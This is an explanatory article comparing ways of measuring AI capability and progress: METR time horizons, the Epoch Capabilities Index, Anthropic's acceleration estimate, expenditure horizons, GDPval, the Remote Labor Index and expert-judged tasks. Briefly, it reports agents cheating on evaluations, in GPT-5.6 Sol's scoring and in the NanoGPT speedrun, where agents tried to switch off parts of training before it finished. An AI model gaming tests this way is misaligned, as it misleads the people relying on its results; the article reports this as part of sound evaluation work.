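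METR (2026) soon lowered its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 870 minutes to 719 after correcting a regularisation mistake. The estimate's wide interval includes GPT-5.2's 394 minutes, and excluding the public tasks removes most of the apparent gain over GPT-5.2.

Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Thomas Kwa writes in METR's January note that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that he sees little point in caring whether a model is 10 or 20% above the previous best.

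Noisy estimates can still be useful. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR. In January she had forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. In early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Very large differences between models are even safer to rely on. On TH1.1, the intervals for the first version of GPT-4 and for GPT-5 are far apart.

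The data for the two models in Akimov's comparison support the weaker claim that Claude Opus 4.6 probably does better than GPT-5.2 on METR's tasks, though it is unclear by how much.

### A model report

A model's name and a number of hours aren't enough to identify a time horizon. According to Faisal's article, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take people about a working week. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, puts the same model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A 40-hour week is 60 to 160 times as long, but neither figure disproves the other, because the post used a different task suite and required the model to answer without a chain of thought, the reasoning it normally writes out first.

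A report should therefore name the agent and its scaffold, the task suite, the success rate, the interval, the scoring rule, the date and the people whose time sets the scale. The token budget belongs there too if the evaluator has published it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test of this format, because its result depends so heavily on the scoring rule:

In June 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in the ReAct scaffold, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The tasks come from TH1.1, a suite that mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled professional who is new to the problem, and most lengths of eight hours or more are estimates. A program scored each attempt, and METR counted detected cheating as failure. Discarding those attempts instead would give 71 hours, with an interval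 of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers neither figure robust. The result does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger or weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

In a one-sentence summary, the interval matters more than a precise point estimate. For example: "In METR's tests in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled newcomer somewhere between 5 and 40 hours, with cheating counted as failure."

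## Choosing another measure when the horizon does not fit the question

A time horizon is little help to a company that wants to compare models across many kinds of work, decide whether to pay engineers or an agent, or find out whether clients would accept the agent's work. Other measures suit these questions better, but most lack the horizon's main advantage, a unit that people understand without knowing the test.

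### Ranking models across many benchmarks

Developers rarely test all their models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop separating the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around both problems by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI describes this as stitching. Wherever several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder and by how much. The method is a form of item response theory that treats a whole benchmark like a single exam question:

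score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The table of known scores can have many gaps.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have an α of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. These scores fit the formula only if the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult. If a second model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one, then the third is 20 points more capable than the second, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

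Like other scales from item response theory, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI had to choose them. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). If it had set them at 0 and 100 instead, a model that now scores 160 would score 150 with the same benchmark results.

*General capability*, a forum essay on charting AI progress, argues that a chart of AI capability needs at least equal steps, and also a true zero before anyone can call one model ten times better than another. The essay gives the example of Celsius, which has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so two degrees is not twice as hot as one. ECI has no true zero either, so a model with 160 points is not 7% more capable than one with 150.

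Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into the expected score on each benchmark. These curves are useful to readers who already know what a given score on that benchmark means in practice.

The index covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite. A single number can summarise them because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. With correlations at that level, a model can still be strong in mathematics and poor at using a computer, and its ECI score would not show this.

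Small differences in ECI are also unreliable. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024 scores 135.2, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because its score is fixed at 130.0 by definition. Since 130.0 falls within Gemini's interval, the data can't establish which model is stronger.

ECI and time horizons can also give different estimates of when progress sped up and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both series show faster progress after reasoning models appeared.

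METR's November 2026 update also includes MCI, presumably METR's own capabilities index. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix. Scores on two such indexes are comparable only if the indexes share a scale and enough benchmarks, so an MCI score can't be treated as an ECI score.

### Measuring the pace of progress at Anthropic

An index of this kind produced one of the most discussed results of 2026. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its central finding, as quoted in Zvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence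 interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that is right, Anthropic made in one year the progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace.

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

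Changing the arbitrary zero or unit would affect both slopes equally, so this ratio doesn't depend on either. It does depend on whether a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. If an index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, the rate of progress appears to have nearly doubled. But if each of the later points were worth half as much, the real gains would be 10 and 9.5, and there would be no acceleration.

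METR's time horizons would have been a poor measure for this question because estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1 and the assessment included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

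The choice of analysis matters even more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR considers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

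METR also acknowledges that the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports, and that AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public data came from catching up with the leading models. METR is therefore more cautious than the confidence interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

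No index can show why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It bases this partly on interviews and internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The figure of 1.9 is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

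### Comparing people and agents at the same cost

A time horizon doesn't account for what the agent costs. This matters little while agents fail long before they have cost as much as a person, but a great deal once an agent keeps improving its result for thousands of dollars. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this case called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

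The measure requires two curves, one for people and one for the agent, that show how much improvement each amount of money buys. In this invented example, people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500, while the agent finds the easy improvements quickly and then runs out of ideas:

| Budget | Improvement by people | Improvement by agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
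| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.3% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. Running a second copy of the agent for another $1,000 would not bring another 1%, because it would probably find the same easy improvements as the first.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024, contestants have cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. A language model's estimate of the effort behind recent contributions was roughly similar.

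METR then ran agents from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. It made six runs, each with a budget of about $10,000, and paid for the experiments as well as the model's tokens. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the final programs again, because training times vary slightly from run to run. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

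These contributions are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the speedrun. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the changes from the better agents were good enough to include, though he regarded most of them as minor adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

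The human cost is the least certain number in the calculation, since it rests on two interviews and a language model's estimates. In the invented example, doubling it to $5,000 for each 1% moves the crossing point from $3,000 to about $6,200, but the agent's improvement at that point rises only from 1.2% to 1.25%. METR makes the same argument about its real curves, where the dollar figure could be badly wrong but the progress that agents can usefully contribute and the ranking of the agents are fairly stable.

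Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents always had access to many graphics processors and used them wastefully. A better set-up would make the agents cheaper, but METR doubts that it would raise their maximum speed-up, because the agents' curves had flattened.

An expenditure horizon has two advantages over a time horizon on this kind of task. It measures the size of the improvement instead of using a pass mark, so each run provides more information about the agent, and it makes the budget explicit. METR also used a problem that people had worked on for a long time, which is closer to real research than an exercise with easy gains. But the method needs a task with one clear number to improve and fairly steady returns to effort. If progress comes from rare breakthroughs, months apart, neither curve can be measured well.

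At $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work, but this is not a 22-hour time horizon. The $3,300 includes the cost of experiments, and the agent has matched what people would achieve with that budget on only one problem. The measure will also stop working if agents become better value than people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross.

METR's published horizons from July are probably too low for current models. The strongest model in the test was Claude Opus 4.8, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports better results for newer models in a related contest limited to the training algorithm. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of a performance gap in that contest, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%. The contest and the scoring are different, so these results can't be converted into dollars.

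### Judging the quality of paid work

A client cares whether a report, design or video is as good as a professional's, and METR's pass marks don't show this. In two benchmarks, people make that comparison.

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished document or file for each. Other professionals compare the professional's version with the AI's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, just under 48%, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

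The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Each of its 240 projects comes with the original brief, the client's files and the work that a freelancer delivered. The projects include architecture, animation, video and game development, and took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

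In results published within a few weeks of each other, the best AI systems scored nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects, although both benchmarks test paid professional work. GDPval's tasks are shorter and supply most of the necessary context, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to handle unusual file types and check how the result looks or sounds. These scores are too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but the gap between them shows why a headline about "professional work" needs to name its benchmark.

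Both benchmarks cover many more occupations than METR's tasks and measure differences in quality that METR's pass-or-fail scoring misses. But neither score shows how success changes with task length. A GDPval score of 71% does not mean that AI can do 71% of anyone's job. In the other 29% of comparisons, the professional's version is sometimes clearly better, and the score counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous error as the same loss.

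### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI measures its agents on work that its researchers actually give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose considerably between March and October 2026:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories from August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

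Unlike benchmark results, these results come from real tasks, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and the mix of tasks can change. An agent's success rate may stay the same as it improves because researchers give it harder work, or rise without any improvement because they hand over more routine monitoring.

The success rate also does not measure what people achieve with an agent's help. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Such survey answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agent that fails half of its longer tasks can still be very valuable to someone who checks and corrects its work.

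### Naam's case against the horizon charts

Naam argues that such data show the horizon charts are inaccurate for real work, and increasingly so. He cites 80% horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that the 80% horizons forecasters derive from benchmarks are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

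Naam derives the longer horizons in this comparison from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points; METR did not measure them. Multiplying his figures gives about nine hours for the comparison with OpenAI and six for the one with Google, while the highest 80% horizon on his version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap therefore counts partly against extrapolating METR's results, which Naam also criticizes.

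The two sides also measure human time differently, since METR's task lengths come from people who are new to the problem. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold difference, but not a 33-fold or 41-fold one. On four problems, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers' time and the same ratio applies, a 16-minute task would take the contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. This could account for most of the gap or for only a modest part of it. The question remains open because the ratio comes from only four problems and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates.

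Success also means something different. METR writes its instructions so that a stranger can follow them. At OpenAI, the agent has to complete a researcher's request without human intervention, even if the request is vague or depends on unwritten knowledge. A person new to the team might also need help with such a request. Naam's adjustment accounts for part of this difference, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement.

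Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing, depends on the success rate he chose. A rough calculation from the table above shows how. It assumes that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws a logistic curve through the two results for each month:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

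The 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. This means it doubles about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart. The 80% horizon hardly grows. Both 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks in the table, so they depend almost entirely on the slope of the curve, and two results per month are very little data for fitting one. Still, the calculation suggests that OpenAI's agents improved quickly on long tasks while their reliability on short ones improved much more slowly. Naam's conclusion that real-world progress is slow holds for reliability on short tasks but not for performance on long ones.

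He is right that a horizon measured on METR's suite overstates what an agent can reliably do, unaided, with the requests of a working research team, and this is the point that matters most to people who plan around these charts. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI made a similar comparison and found its models weaker on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. But the data do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and a chart of "real" task lengths would have its own problems, because the times would be estimated and the mix of work would shift.

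### Work that no program can score

Developers train models intensively on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. A benchmark of such tasks may therefore overstate progress in work that calls for judgement, such as choosing a research direction. METR added tasks that call for judgement to its November 2026 update.

In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

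However, METR rates the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar and still not be one that METR's staff would want to use in their own work.

These expert-judged tasks are a valuable addition because the judges can recognise a pointless evaluation that would pass every automatic check. But a label such as "borderline above the bar" has no unit, and standards may differ between judges or change from year to year. Human time is also a poor scale for this work, because a person could spend a week designing an evaluation and still produce a bad one. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who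 welcomed the new tasks, also thinks much more work is needed.

For now, expert judgments are best used as a check on the other measures. If an index or a time horizon rises quickly while expert judges see little improvement, the progress may be limited to work that a program can score.

### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long are the software tasks an agent can complete? | Time horizon | Human working time, at a stated success rate | Covers self-contained tasks, mostly scored by programs |
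| Which model is stronger overall? | ECI | Points on an arbitrary scale | Hides strengths and weaknesses in particular fields |
| Is one developer progressing faster than before? | Growth of an index such as AECI | Ratio of two growth rates | Depends on the models, the break date and equal steps along the scale |
| Up to what budget is an agent better value than a person? | Expenditure horizon | Dollars | Needs a single number to improve and an estimate of human costs |
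| Is a piece of work as good as a professional's? | GDPval | Share of comparisons won or tied | Supplies context that real jobs often lack |
| Would a client accept a whole project? | Remote Labor Index | Share of projects accepted | Separates weak agents poorly, because most fail nearly everything |
| How often do agents finish real research tasks alone? | OpenAI's internal success rates | Percentage by estimated task length | Outsiders can't repeat it, and the mix of tasks changes |
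| Can AI do work that calls for judgement? | METR's judgement tasks | Experts' ratings | Has no fixed scale and few judges |
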